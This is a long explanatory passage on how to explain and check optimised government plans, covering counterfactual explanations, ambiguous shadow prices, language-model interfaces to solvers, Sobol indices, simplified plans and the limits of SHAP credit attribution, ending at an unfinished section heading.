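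A *weak* counterfactual is a change that makes at least one best plan meet the request. Here roads would have to be worth 3. At that value, every plan on the line from (3, 1) to (1.5, 2.5) scores 12. Some best plans therefore give roads €2m, but the solver may still return the one that gives them €1m.

A *strong* counterfactual is a change that makes every best plan meet the request. Any value above 3 works, however close to 3, so there is no smallest one. Kurtz and colleagues prove that, in general, a smallest strong counterfactual may not exist, and suspect that this caused some of the numerical trouble in their tests.

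A *relative* counterfactual is a change that lets some plan meet the request while scoring at least a chosen share of today's best score. If the share is 100%, roads need to be worth only 2.5, because the plan (2, 2) then scores 6 + 5 = 11. But the optimiser would still recommend (3, 1), which then scores 11.5. A department that raised the value of its projects to 2.5 would get nothing extra unless the government had agreed in advance to accept the lower-scoring plan.

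The same thing happened when Kurtz and colleagues worked through a small food-aid problem with two suppliers. The cheapest basket was 1,750 grams of wheat, all from the first supplier. The second supplier wanted to sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative answer was to cut her wheat price from 500 to 29.1, but the cheapest basket then contained only her wheat and none of her beans or rice. The weak answer was to cut her bean price from 1,434 to 150 and her rice price from 1,336 to 75. That produced a tie for the cheapest basket, and the solver still selected the one supplied entirely by her competitor. Kurtz and colleagues found no strong answer within two hours.

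Relative counterfactuals are much easier to compute, because the computer doesn't have to prove that the new plan is best. Kurtz and colleagues calculated them for a standard collection of linear programs with up to 22,275 variables. The largest group averaged about five seconds each, and none reached the 30-minute limit. Weak counterfactuals for the full food-aid problem took up to a minute when only prices could change, but reached the one-hour limit when the foods' nutrients could change as well. These experiments measured only computing time and the size of the changes, and no suppliers or aid officials took part.

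An easier way to answer a department that feels overlooked is to add its request as a constraint and solve again. With *y* ≥ 2, the best plan is (2, 2), worth 10, so granting the roads department's request costs €1m a year. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using both methods, and the cost of granting a request is probably the more useful number for a council.

Neither method makes a plan acceptable to people it hurts. Kurtz and colleagues describe an optimised timetable for Boston's public schools that would have saved $12 million a year and cut the share of high school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. It would also have changed the start times of 85% of schools, and the district dropped it after fierce opposition from some of them. The researchers use this example to argue for counterfactual explanations, but it may better support adding the size of the disruption to the objective,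 since a parent who can't get to work on time gains little from learning which parameter would have spared their school.

### Where the prices mislead

The region's small problem has one best plan and one valid set of prices. Many real problems don't, and software may give no warning.

Suppose three of the nine planners leave. The best plan is still (3, 1), but it now uses up the planners as well as the budget and the college places. Mathematicians call such a solution *degenerate*, because more limits meet at that corner than are needed to fix its position. The prices 2, 0 and 1 still prove that no plan can beat 11. So do the prices 0, ⅔ and 2⅓, since 6 × ⅔ + 3 × 2⅓ = 11. Depending on which software the council uses, it might therefore see a report that another €1m of budget is worth €2m or that it is worth nothing. An extra million would add nothing, because nobody is free to plan the roads,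 but losing a million would cost €2m. The council can find both figures by solving again with the budget slightly higher and slightly lower.

Fellahi found this disagreement in a standard test problem with 27 constraints and 32 variables. The solvers HiGHS, Gurobi and CPLEX all reached the same best score. For one constraint, HiGHS and Gurobi gave a shadow price of −2.27 and CPLEX gave 0. For another, Gurobi gave −2.09 and the other two gave 0. All of these prices were equally valid, but a reviewer who saw only one solver's results would have had no reason to suspect that there were others.

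Whole-number decisions cause a different problem, because a region can't build half a clinic. If the region could spend only whole millions on each programme, (3, 1) would still be best and the proof would still hold, but adding half a million to the budget would gain nothing, although the price of 2 predicts a gain of €1m. If the colleges had room for only €2.5m, the best whole-number plan would be (2, 2), worth 10, while the prices would prove only that no plan can score above 10.5. The reviewer can close this gap because whole-number plans have whole-number scores, so none can beat 10. In larger problems, the solver splits the possibilities into cases, such as "at most two clinics" and "at least three", and finds a ceiling for each. A full proof may contain millions of cases, which a computer can check but nobody could present to a council as a reason for the plan.

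In one of Fellahi's examples, a factory assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest possible cost, which is 43. If the factory could split tasks between lines, the cost would be 41.5, and the shadow price of an extra unit of capacity on line A would be 0.5. In the real problem, where tasks can't be split, an extra unit on line A saves 2, even though the best assignment uses only three of the line's six units. The saving comes from fitting two tasks on the line that together need seven units.

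When Fellahi asked for shadow prices on whole-number problems, most of the solvers and modelling tools returned an error or nothing. HiGHS returned 0.0, which a reader could easily take to mean that extra capacity has no value. The pyoptexplain library reports that no price exists and separately offers the prices of the easier problem, labelled as belonging to that problem. The evaluation covered the software's output and speed and involved no decision makers.

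Interactions can invalidate the proof. Suppose that finishing the road network takes €2.5m and that a finished network brings in an extra €3m a year. The plan (1.5, 2.5) then scores 9.5 + 3 = 12.5 and beats (3, 1). Yet every small change to (3, 1) lowers its score, so an optimiser that improves a plan in small steps could stop there. The prices would still correctly describe small changes to the limits, but they would no longer prove that the plan is best, because the score is no longer 3*x* + 2*y*.

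This problem is *non-convex*, which here means that a plan can be the best among similar plans without being the best overall. If every curve in the equations shows diminishing returns, such a plan is also the best overall, and price-based proofs generally still work. The childcare and training grants in the earlier example don't meet this condition, since each makes the other more valuable. Solvers can still prove some non-convex plans optimal by splitting the problem into cases, as they do for whole numbers, but the computation needed can grow very quickly with the number of levers.

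If the score comes from a simulation or a trained network that the optimiser can only run, there may be no usable equations to add up. An analyst can still change each variable slightly and record how the score changes. The results describe only plans close to the recommended one, so they can't rule out a better plan that differs more from it.

### Explanations without a price list

Counterfactuals don't depend on shadow prices, so they could in principle explain whole-number plans, but they are hard to find. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a computer that could solve ordinary whole-number problems instantly would probably have no fast method for finding the counterfactuals. This is true even when only one constraint may change.

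The program was tested 960 times on small problems that involved choosing from 10 to 40 items, with the numbers in the constraint allowed to change by up to 5%. It found the smallest sufficient change in 668 cases and showed that none existed in 250. It reached the ten-hour limit in the other 42. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) later took an approach based on *decision trees*, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions.

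In the cases where Engelhardt and colleagues found an answer, the weights had to change by only 0.25% on average. If a village would have got its clinic with 0.25% more residents, the choice was close to a tie, and the council may as well decide on other grounds. These tests again measured whether the method worked and how long it took, and involved no decision makers.

Another approach is to summarise the optimiser's behaviour with a simple formula. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, runs a system on many slightly altered inputs and fits a straight line to the results. LIME was designed for predictions, which usually have one output, whereas a plan has many outputs that must fit together. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) shows what can go wrong in a problem with two levers and a limit of 10. When a separate line was fitted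 to each lever, the two lines together described a plan that used 11.7, which the limit does not allow.

Their method, CLEMO, fits all the lines at once. It penalises them if the predicted plan breaks a constraint, or if the predicted score differs from the score of the predicted plan. It can explain any solving method, including rules of thumb, but it needs the constraints written down. The researchers compared it with LIME-style lines on 40 problems, each about filling a limited space with the most valuable mix of 25 items. CLEMO cut the mismatch in scores by more than half and the constraint violations by more than 99%, but its lines fitted the optimiser's real answers less well. The researchers put the increase in error at roughly 20%, although their detailed results show 10% to 12%.

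The improvement almost disappeared on a harder problem, planning routes for four vehicles and 16 customers, where the score mismatch fell by 5% and the constraint violations by 3%. Otto and colleagues call this significantly more coherent, which seems overstated. They measured accuracy, coherence and, for the 25-item problems, whether the explanation stayed similar with new samples. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

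A coherent explanation can still miss the main point, as the training and roads problem shows. CLEMO's experiments mostly vary each number by around 20%. If an analyst drew 1,000 values for the return on roads in this way, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, only about six would be above 3. The plan would be (3, 1) in nearly all the samples, and the fitted line would be almost flat. A reader would conclude that the return on roads hardly affects the plan, but spending on roads jumps from €1m to €2.5m once the return passes 3. Best plans in linear programs tend to jump between corners like this, so the exact range over which the plan stays the same is a better explanation whenever the solver can provide it.

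The University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* describes a related project by Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi. They train a machine learning model on an optimiser's decisions, again using the problem of filling a limited space, then apply explanation methods to that model to show which constraints mattered and what ruled an option out. A delivery drone's operator might read that battery limits took priority over the value of the parcels. The university says the method can identify fragile or high-risk decisions before anyone acts on them, but its announcement reports no accuracy figures and no trial with operators. Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards also applies, since the second model's decisions may differ from the optimiser's in the cases where the operator needs an explanation.

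### Asking in ordinary language

Most council members will never read a table of shadow prices, but they could type a question. Several research groups have connected language models to solvers so that people can ask about a plan in ordinary language. The language model turns the question into a change to the equations, the solver finds the new best plan, and the language model describes the result.

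*Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents EOR, which is designed to answer "what if" questions. In one example, an airline asks what would happen if it could use no more than 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another. EOR adds these limits as two constraints, solves the problem again and reports that the cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000. The researchers tested EOR on 30 problems with ten questions each. Using GPT-4 Turbo and one worked example, it found the right new solution 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the same language model without EOR. Without the worked example, the figures were 88% and 63%.

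Operations research specialists also scored the explanations without knowing which system had written them. EOR averaged about 9.4 out of 10, and the plain language model about 5.5. But the specialists scored only explanations of correct solutions, so the scores don't show how convincing EOR sounds when it is wrong. They were judging the writing, and nobody had to use it to make a decision.

EOR's explanations could mislead a council about how much a change matters, because Zhang and colleagues measure importance partly by counting how many entries in the equations the change alters. In the region, cutting planners from nine to six alters one entry and has no effect on the plan. Cutting the budget from €4m to €3m also alters one entry, but costs €2m a year. The change in the score is a much better guide to importance.

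OptiChat (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) handles a wider range of questions. For "why not" questions, it adds a constraint that forces the alternative into the plan, then solves the problem again. For questions about small changes in a limit, it looks up the shadow prices. If some variables must be whole numbers, it replies that this kind of answer isn't available, with a suggestion to ask about a specific change instead.

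The researchers recruited 29 people with at least a year's experience in optimisation, mainly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, to write a test of 172 questions, with reference answers, about 24 optimisation models. With OpenAI's o3, OptiChat answered 89% correctly overall and 78% of the "why not" questions. It answered 94% of the questions about shadow prices correctly when the language model only had to select ready-made functions, and none without those functions. Newer language models would probably do better. The test measured whether OptiChat's answers matched the reference answers, and no managers or officials used OptiChat to make a decision.

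The kind of mistake matters more to a reviewer than the overall rate. About two-thirds of o3's errors were errors of logic, where the software ran without reporting an error but answered a different question from the one asked. If the roads department asks, "Why not spend more on roads?", the language model might add *y* ≥ 2, which lowers the best score from 11 to 10, or *y* ≥ 3, which lowers it to 6. Both answers are correct for the constraint used, and either could come with a fluent explanation, but the second makes a modest request appear to lower the score five times as much. Chen and colleagues checked the added constraints by hand when they marked the "why not" answers. The region can do the same if the interface always shows the constraint beside the answer, in words such as "at least €3m for roads", so that the department can check that it matches the request.

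## Reducing the plan to a few variables or a simple rule

Even if software answers questions about a plan clearly, the plan still has 100 settings. The reviewer's job would be far easier if a few of them produced nearly all the gain, or if the settings followed from a short rule. The reviewer can measure whether either is true, and can also run the optimiser again to find a shorter plan and see how much of the gain is lost.

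### When the arithmetic keeps a plan short

When a linear program has only a few limits, a plan may need only a few levers. Suppose the region can choose among 100 programmes to fund, and the only limits are the budget and the number of planners. Then there is a best plan that funds at most two programmes.

To see why, suppose a best plan funds training, cycle paths and roads, which need one, two and three planners per million euros. The region could take €1m each from training and roads and put the €2m into cycle paths. This uses the same money and the same four planners. Neither this move nor its reverse can raise the score, because the plan is already best. In a linear program, one move gains exactly what the other loses, so both leave the score unchanged. The region can therefore keep moving money in one direction until one of the three programmes has none. Such a move exists whenever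 a plan funds more programmes than there are shared limits.

In general, if a linear program has a best plan, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting simple limits on single variables. Stigler's diet problem had 77 foods and nine nutritional minimums, so at least one of the cheapest diets uses nine foods or fewer.

The result is weaker when individual levers have maximums, as training did. With two shared limits, all but two programmes then get either nothing or their maximum, and dozens may get the maximum. If 100 tax rates and fees share 30 constraints, at least 70 of them can be at the bottom or top of their legal range. Such a plan is easy to describe but may change almost every rate and fee. Diminishing returns remove the guarantee altogether because they make it better to spread resources. In the 100-attribute economy, for example, the best state had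 every attribute at 1.

### Measuring how much each lever matters

For world models that are not linear, analysts can use *Sobol indices*, which divide the variation in an outcome among the levers and their interactions. Let every lever vary at random and independently over its range, and let V be the variance of the score. V then splits into a part for each lever, each pair, each triple and so on:

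V = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + ΣVᵢⱼₖ + …

The *first-order index* of lever i, Sᵢ = Vᵢ ÷ V, is the share of V due to that lever alone. The *total index* Tᵢ is the share due to all the parts that include lever i, so Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the share due to its interactions with other levers.

An interaction can have a small index and still add a lot to the recommended plan. If the childcare subsidy and the training grant are each equally likely to be at their old or new level, the four possible gains are €0, €20, €40 and €110, with a variance of about 1,719. Childcare alone accounts for 61% of this variance, training alone for 29% and their interaction for 9%, although the interaction provides €50 of the €110 gain. Childcare's index is based on its average effect with and without the training grant, which is €40 + €25 = €65, so it already includes half of the €50.

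As *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018) notes, *d* levers have 2ᵈ − 1 indices, so analysts with many levers usually compute only the first-order and total ones. To estimate a total index, they take a random plan, redraw lever i and leave the rest alone:

Tᵢ = average of (change in score)² ÷ 2V.

With 1,000 random plans and 100 levers, this takes 101,000 runs of the world model.

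The same calculation works for any outcome the model tracks, and it can find the harm that did not show up in the 4,950 charts. Suppose each lever is equally likely to be at today's setting or the planned one, and patients miss 6,000 appointments only when the bus, clinic and parking changes all occur. The variance in missed appointments then splits into seven equal parts: three for the single levers, three for the pairs and one for the triple. Each of the three levers has a total index of 4/7, or 57%, and the other 97 have zero. The method is less reliable for rarer combinations, because a harm that needs ten changes at once would appear in only one random plan in 1,024.

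Adding up the total indices gives the *average dimension*, the typical number of levers in the parts that make up the variance. It is 1 if the levers don't interact, 1.09 for childcare and training, and 1.71 for the missed appointments. The related *effective dimension* is the number of dimensions a problem seems to have in practice. Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, traces the idea to a 1951 study of neutron chain reactions, where a calculation with more than 20 inputs behaved as if it had four or five.

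Owen describes two modern definitions of dimension, which can give very different answers. One is the smallest *s* such that the parts of the function that each depend on at most *s* inputs together account for 99% of the variance. The other is the smallest *s* such that the first *s* inputs, in a given order, account for that share. For a security based on 30 years of mortgage payments, with 360 monthly interest rates as inputs, about 99.96% of the variance came from inputs acting individually, so its dimension was 1 by the first definition. But another researcher, using a slightly different test on ten such securities, found that an accurate value required between 42 and 338 of the inputs. A plan can likewise have almost no interactions between its variables and still depend on most of them.

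*Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models* (Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues, 2019) recommends Sobol indices for ranking the parameters of such models. But the ranking depends on how far the analyst lets each input vary, a weakness that *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) examines. If the output changes linearly with a lever, letting the lever vary over only a tenth of its range cuts its contribution to the output's variance to a hundredth. The reviewer should therefore ask which ranges the analyst used before accepting that a lever hardly matters.

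### Combinations of levers

Sometimes many levers matter, but only through one combination. Suppose the number of bus passengers depends only on the gap between the parking charge and the bus fare. Sobol indices would show that both levers matter, but not that raising both by a euro leaves the number of passengers unchanged.

An *active subspace* is a small set of directions, each a combination of levers, along which the score changes most. To find it, analysts calculate the slope of the score with respect to every lever at many random plans and put the averages in a table:

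Cᵢⱼ = average of (slope for lever i × slope for lever j).

They then compute the table's *eigenvectors*, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each eigenvector has an *eigenvalue*, which is the average squared slope in that direction. In the bus example, the two slopes are always equal and opposite. If the average square of each is 1, the table has 1s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. The eigenvalue is 2 for moving the two prices in opposite directions and 0 for moving them together.

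*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeping the directions before the largest gap, and warns that some functions have no active subspace. If two directions are enough, the reviewer can plot the score of a 100-lever plan on a single map. The directions may still be hard to interpret, because each can mix all 100 levers in different proportions.

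A similar pattern appears in many scientific models. Their results respond strongly to a few *stiff* combinations of parameters and barely at all to the many *sloppy* ones. Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, looked for it in a simulated economy of firms and households called Mark-0 and in several standard macroeconomic models. They changed each parameter slightly, recorded how the simulated economy responded over time, and computed

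Hᵢⱼ = average of (relative response to parameter i × relative response to parameter j),

where each response is per proportional change in the parameter. This is much like the table for active subspaces, but it describes one setting of the parameters instead of the whole range.

All seven models were sloppy, including one with 51 parameters. In Mark-0, which has 14 parameters, a change in the sloppiest direction must be about 300 times as large as one in the stiffest direction to have the same effect. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues warn that stiff directions typically mix many parameters, so tests that change one parameter at a time may miss them. This is less of a concern for the stiffest direction, which in their results lay almost exactly along a single parameter in five of the seven models. The second-stiffest direction often mixed parameters more.

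This is encouraging for the region, but most of the parameters describe how people, firms and random shocks behave, and a government can't set them. A model can be sloppy in those parameters and still respond to all 100 levers. The stiffest directions in Mark-0 also pointed towards sudden switches, such as from constant high unemployment to a low but fluctuating rate. Near such a switch, small changes in a few combinations of parameters can have very large effects.

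### Asking for a shorter plan

The most direct test is to ask the optimiser for the best plan that changes at most *k* levers. The analyst gives each lever an on/off variable *zᵢ*, equal to 1 if the lever may move and 0 if it must stay at today's setting, and adds two constraints:

|new setting − today's setting| ≤ range of the lever × zᵢ

z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀ ≤ k.

The *price of simplicity* is the gain from the full plan minus the gain from the best plan that uses only *k* levers. Suppose the levers don't interact and the full plan raises average income by the promised €1,200. The table compares a plan in which each lever's benefit is 0.7 times that of the previous lever with a plan in which all 100 levers contribute equally.

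| Levers changed | Gain if each benefit is 0.7 times the last | Gain if all are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €360 (30%) | €12 (1%) |
| 3 | €788 (66%) | €36 (3%) |
| 7 | €1,101 (92%) | €84 (7%) |
| 20 | €1,199 (99.9%) | €240 (20%) |

In the first case, dropping 93 levers costs €99 per household, while in the second it loses nearly all of the gain. The average dimension is 1 in both cases, so the reviewer can't use it to tell them apart. The individual Sobol indices differ between the cases, but they make the first plan look simpler than it is. Because variance depends on the square of each effect, the top seven levers account for 99.3% of the variance but only 92% of the gain.

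When levers interact, the analyst has to solve the problem again for each *k* instead of taking the top *k* from a ranked list. In the earlier choice between two packages, the best one-lever plan is roads, at €90, and the best two-lever plan is childcare and training, at €110. These plans have no lever in common, so an analyst who started with roads and looked for something to add would never find the better pair.

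There are about 16 billion ways to choose seven levers from 100, so if the world model is a simulation, the analyst may have to settle for a good short plan without proof that it is the best. The reviewer then knows that the best short plan would lose no more than the loss they measured for this one.

### When no part of the plan says anything

Some outcomes have no useful short list of levers. Suppose each of the 100 levers is set to either −1 (low) or +1 (high), and the outcome is the product of all 100 settings. Someone who knows 99 of the settings still can't tell whether the outcome is −1 or +1, because the last setting can flip the sign. Every Sobol index is zero except the one for all 100 levers together. Every total index is 100%, so the average dimension is 100. If the levers can also take values in between, all 100 directions are equally important and there is no gap in the eigenvalues.

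The search for a short plan gives a misleading answer here. If today's product is −1, changing any one lever makes it +1, so the optimiser finds a one-lever plan with as large a gain as changing many. That plan works only while the other 99 levers stay where they are. A reviewer can catch this by varying the other levers at random and checking whether the short plan still helps.

This outcome still follows a short rule: the number of low levers must be even. So a reviewer may be able to understand how the score works although no small group of levers explains it.

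Real policies rarely depend on whether a count is odd or even, but milder versions are plausible. A housing scheme that needs ten permits gains nothing from the first nine. In a finance example, *Effective dimensionality reduction for Greeks computation using Randomized QMC*, Albieri, Kucherenko and colleagues (2025) simulated a share price in 32 random steps to value an option, and calculated how quickly the option's sensitivity to the share price changes. With the simplest method, the average dimension was 30.4 out of a possible 32. It fell to 2.3 after they rearranged the random inputs so that the first one determined the final price, and smoothed the payoff formula. Analysts should therefore try describing a plan differently before concluding that it is too entangled to simplify, perhaps by using the gap between two prices instead of the prices themselves.

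Some evidence from economic policy favours simplicity. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2006), in *Optimal Simple and Implementable Monetary and Fiscal Rules*, found that the best simple rules for interest rates and taxes gave people in their model virtually the same welfare as the best policy of any kind. However, simple rules that raised interest rates when output rose could cause significant losses. These results and the sloppy models suggest that outcomes rarely depend on dozens of levers at once in the models economists build. But economists often build models to be simple, and none of these studies optimised 100 levers, so the region still has to test its own plan.

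### Rules for repeated decisions

A region that chooses new settings every year, or for each of its towns, may prefer a rule that turns current conditions into a plan. Such a rule makes the decision, whereas local explanations such as CLEMO describe a decision afterwards. In *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) have the optimiser choose a small decision tree together with the solutions at the ends of its branches. A tree with two questions leads to four complete solutions, and anyone can follow it by hand.

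The method was tested on finding fast routes through a road network. A score of 0% means doing no better than one fixed route, and 100% means taking the best route every time. In artificial networks, a tree with four routes scored about three percentage points below a method that could assign its four routes freely. On real traffic data from Chicago that was not used to build the trees, those with two routes scored 12% and those with four scored 18%. When the trees could use only the day and time, they gave very clear rules, such as "before or after 7 a.m.", but were almost useless, scoring 2% and 3%.

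Goerigk and Hartisch conclude that using an interpretable rule can make the solution only very slightly worse. Their results on the artificial networks support this better than their results on the Chicago data. They did not test a free choice among four routes on the Chicago data, so some of the shortfall there may come from having only four routes. A government should compare the rule with a free choice among the same routes before attributing the shortfall to the rule.

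A rule can also give broad shares and leave the details open. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that these more general rules gave better solutions than the earlier trees. *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation* (Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten, 2026) gives the example of a factory that spends a share *b* = 0.6*f* + 0.2 of its budget on maintenance, where *f* is the share of production that breakdowns disrupt. If breakdowns disrupt 10% of production, maintenance gets 26% of the budget, and if they disrupt 50%, it gets half.

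The researchers tested a rule that divided a budget among four categories, and they limited how many non-zero multipliers it could contain. With 24 multipliers, the rule was nearly optimal on the ten cases used to create it but showed clear signs of overfitting on new ones. A simpler rule can therefore sacrifice less than it appears to, because the more complicated rule would not have delivered its full advantage in practice. As with any promised gain, the reviewer should compare simple and complicated rules on new data.

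Officials often justify a decision by pointing to a similar one that worked. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) builds this into the objective by minimising

α × cost + (1 − α) × difference from past solutions in similar situations,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters. On the Chicago roads, a route as close as possible to past choices took less than 3% longer than the fastest one. On an artificial network, getting most of the way there added about 20%. For the region's plan, the second term would pull the levers back towards familiar settings, where the world model is also more reliable. But a plan that is good because nobody has tried anything like it would score badly, and a precedent doesn't explain why the earlier decision worked.

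This method also needs a way to decide which past situations are similar. In *Feature Selection for Data-Driven Explainable Optimization*, Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose a few features, such as traffic in certain districts, so that situations with similar features have similar solutions. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete* in general, which means that a computer can quickly check how well a proposed choice performs, but probably no method can quickly find the best choice in every case.

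With only 20 past situations, the exact method was often still far from a proven answer after an hour. A simpler search that swapped one feature at a time worked well. In Chicago's city centre, a few features chosen from 121 often led to better routes than comparing the speed on every road. Across the whole city, the chosen features did almost as well as comparing every road.

One version of the problem rewarded a useless explanation. If some feature has the same value in every situation, choosing only that feature makes all situations look equally similar, and the program can then use the most favourable precedents. Aigner and colleagues prevented this by making the program use the least favourable precedents in a tie. "We are responding to the economic climate" has the same flaw, because it would fit almost any plan. A reviewer can test such a statement by asking which plans it would rule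 out.

### What happens to the levers that were dropped

Summarising a long plan is more dangerous than adopting a short one, because a summary ranked by effect on income can leave out bus, clinic and parking changes that the plan still makes. If the government adopts only the top seven levers, buses, clinics and parking stay as they are and those patients keep their appointments. Households miss out on €99 of the predicted gain, or less if the prediction was too high.

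If the government still wants the full plan, the reviewer can find out what the summary leaves out by running the world model once with all 100 changes and once with only the seven, then comparing every outcome the model tracks.

A seven-lever plan can cause harms of its own, especially because the optimiser may push those levers further to make up for the ones it can no longer change. But seven levers, each at its old or new setting, have only 128 combinations, so the reviewer can run them all and check how each affects incomes, appointments and the ferry.

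## When the plan comes from a trained neural network

A reviewer can run combinations of levers on any world model, but shadow prices and one-line proofs need equations that a person can read. A trained neural network has equations too, but far too many for a person to read. A small network might take the region's 100 lever settings, pass them through two layers of 1,000 units each and return a predicted income. Each unit multiplies every number from the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. This network has 100 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,101,000 weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the predictions fit the records.

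If the network has learned the €50 that comes from combining childcare with training, that interaction lies in the joint effect of thousands of weights, and no single weight represents it. Most of those weights also affect other predictions. Some systems have a network output the plan itself, as the tax planner in the AI Economist did.

Researchers have tried to get around this by estimating how much each input contributed to an output, interpreting the numbers inside the network, and asking the system for an explanation.

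### Dividing the credit

The best-known way to divide credit is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the credit of input *i* as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest take values from a reference set of data. The formula amounts to adding the inputs one at a time, noting how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averaging over every possible order.

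The natural reference for the region is today's settings. If the childcare subsidy comes first, it adds €40, and if it comes after the training grant, it adds 110 − 20 = €90, so its credit is the average, €65. The training grant adds €20 or €70, so its credit is €45. The credits add up to the full €110. With 100 levers there are 2¹⁰⁰ groups, so in practice analysts average over a sample of orders. *Verified SHAP* computes provable limits on how far a neural network's exact credits can be from such an estimate.

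The credits hide the interaction, however. Two levers that added €65 and €45 independently would get exactly the same credits, but cancelling the training grant would then cost €45, and here it costs €70. The same thing happens with harms. Suppose three changes together cause 6,000 losses a year, which might be missed appointments or cancelled ferry crossings:

| How the three changes cause the losses | Credit to each | Losses left if one change is undone |
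|---|---|---|
| Each causes 2,000 independently | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| All three are needed, as with the appointments | 2,000 | 0 |
| Any one is enough, as with the ferry | 2,000 | 6,000 |

A council that wants to know whether restoring the rural buses would help can't find out from the credits.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension that also gives credit to combinations. In the childcare example, it would give €40 to the subsidy, €20 to the grant and €50 to the pair, which is what the council wanted to know. But with 100 levers, there are so many pairs and triples that the list soon becomes as hard to read as the plan.

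### A proof that credit can be uninformative

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that the problem extends to questions about small changes to a single input. Their theorem covers any method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if inputs that don't interact each get the credit they would get on their own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative.

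Suppose a reviewer wants to use the credits to decide between two descriptions of what the network does near the plan, such as "a slightly higher fee raises income" and "a slightly higher fee lowers it". Call the chance of recognising the first description when it is true the specificity, and the chance of recognising the second when it is true the sensitivity. For networks of moderate complexity, the theorem says that

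specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where each is the worst case over all the networks that fit the description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the credits guarantee nothing better than a coin.

The proof works by changing a network far from the plan while keeping it the same near the plan. Suppose the building fee is €100 today and €300 in the plan. In one network, the fee's contribution to income rises from €0 today to €50 at a fee of €250, then falls to €40 at €300. In another, it rises from €0 today to €30 at €250 and €40 at €300. The fee gets a credit of €40 in both networks, but a slightly lower fee would increase income in the first and reduce it in the second.

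A credit of zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. For example, a commuter rail subsidy might add €30 by itself but subtract €30 when the plan also pays people to work from home, because the trains then run empty. Its credit would be zero, but dropping it from that plan would gain €30.

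A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the credits to judge whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the point in question, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The region's levers form a table, so slopes are worth checking, though they describe only the effect of very small changes.

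Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly. Suppose a lever's setting can vary by 5%, the reviewer wants to detect any change in output of more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. Then *n* runs at random settings detect such a change with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, with no false alarms. Five runs give at least 92%, so 500 runs would test all 100 levers separately. Testing ten levers jointly, with a detection rate above 90%, would take roughly 20,000 runs by their estimate. Each extra lever multiplies that by about 2.5, so the same guarantee for 100 levers would take something like 10⁴⁰ runs.

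### What later work adds

Credits can also change when nothing about the region has changed. The property tax and the building fee have moved together in the region's records, so training the same network again from different random starting weights may produce one that predicts equally well but relies on the other input. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs move together, no ranking can at once be true to the individual model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every input. They found rankings that were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

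The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the credits. Rankings then flipped less than 1% of the time, and inputs that the data cannot separate came out tied. If the property tax and the building fee tie, a reviewer can't tell from the records which one affected income, so a plan that raises one and cuts the other depends on a guess.

Another response is to credit groups of inputs instead of single inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting single inputs fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that crediting whole groups can succeed. For the region, it would be more honest to list "buses, clinics and parking: 6,000" than to list each separately at 2,000.

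SHAP is still useful, because the obvious alternative, removing one input at a time, is worse at identifying important inputs when several have the same effect. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared the two on models that make decisions from text. One text described a patient with several signs of a stroke. Removing any single word barely changed the model's output, since the remaining signs were enough, so this method ranked filler words highly. Shapley-based methods ranked the three main signs first. Similarly, in the ferry example, undoing one fee changes nothing, but SHAP gives credit to all three. SHAP is good at finding which inputs are involved, but it is poor at predicting what happens when someone changes them.

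### Concepts inside the network

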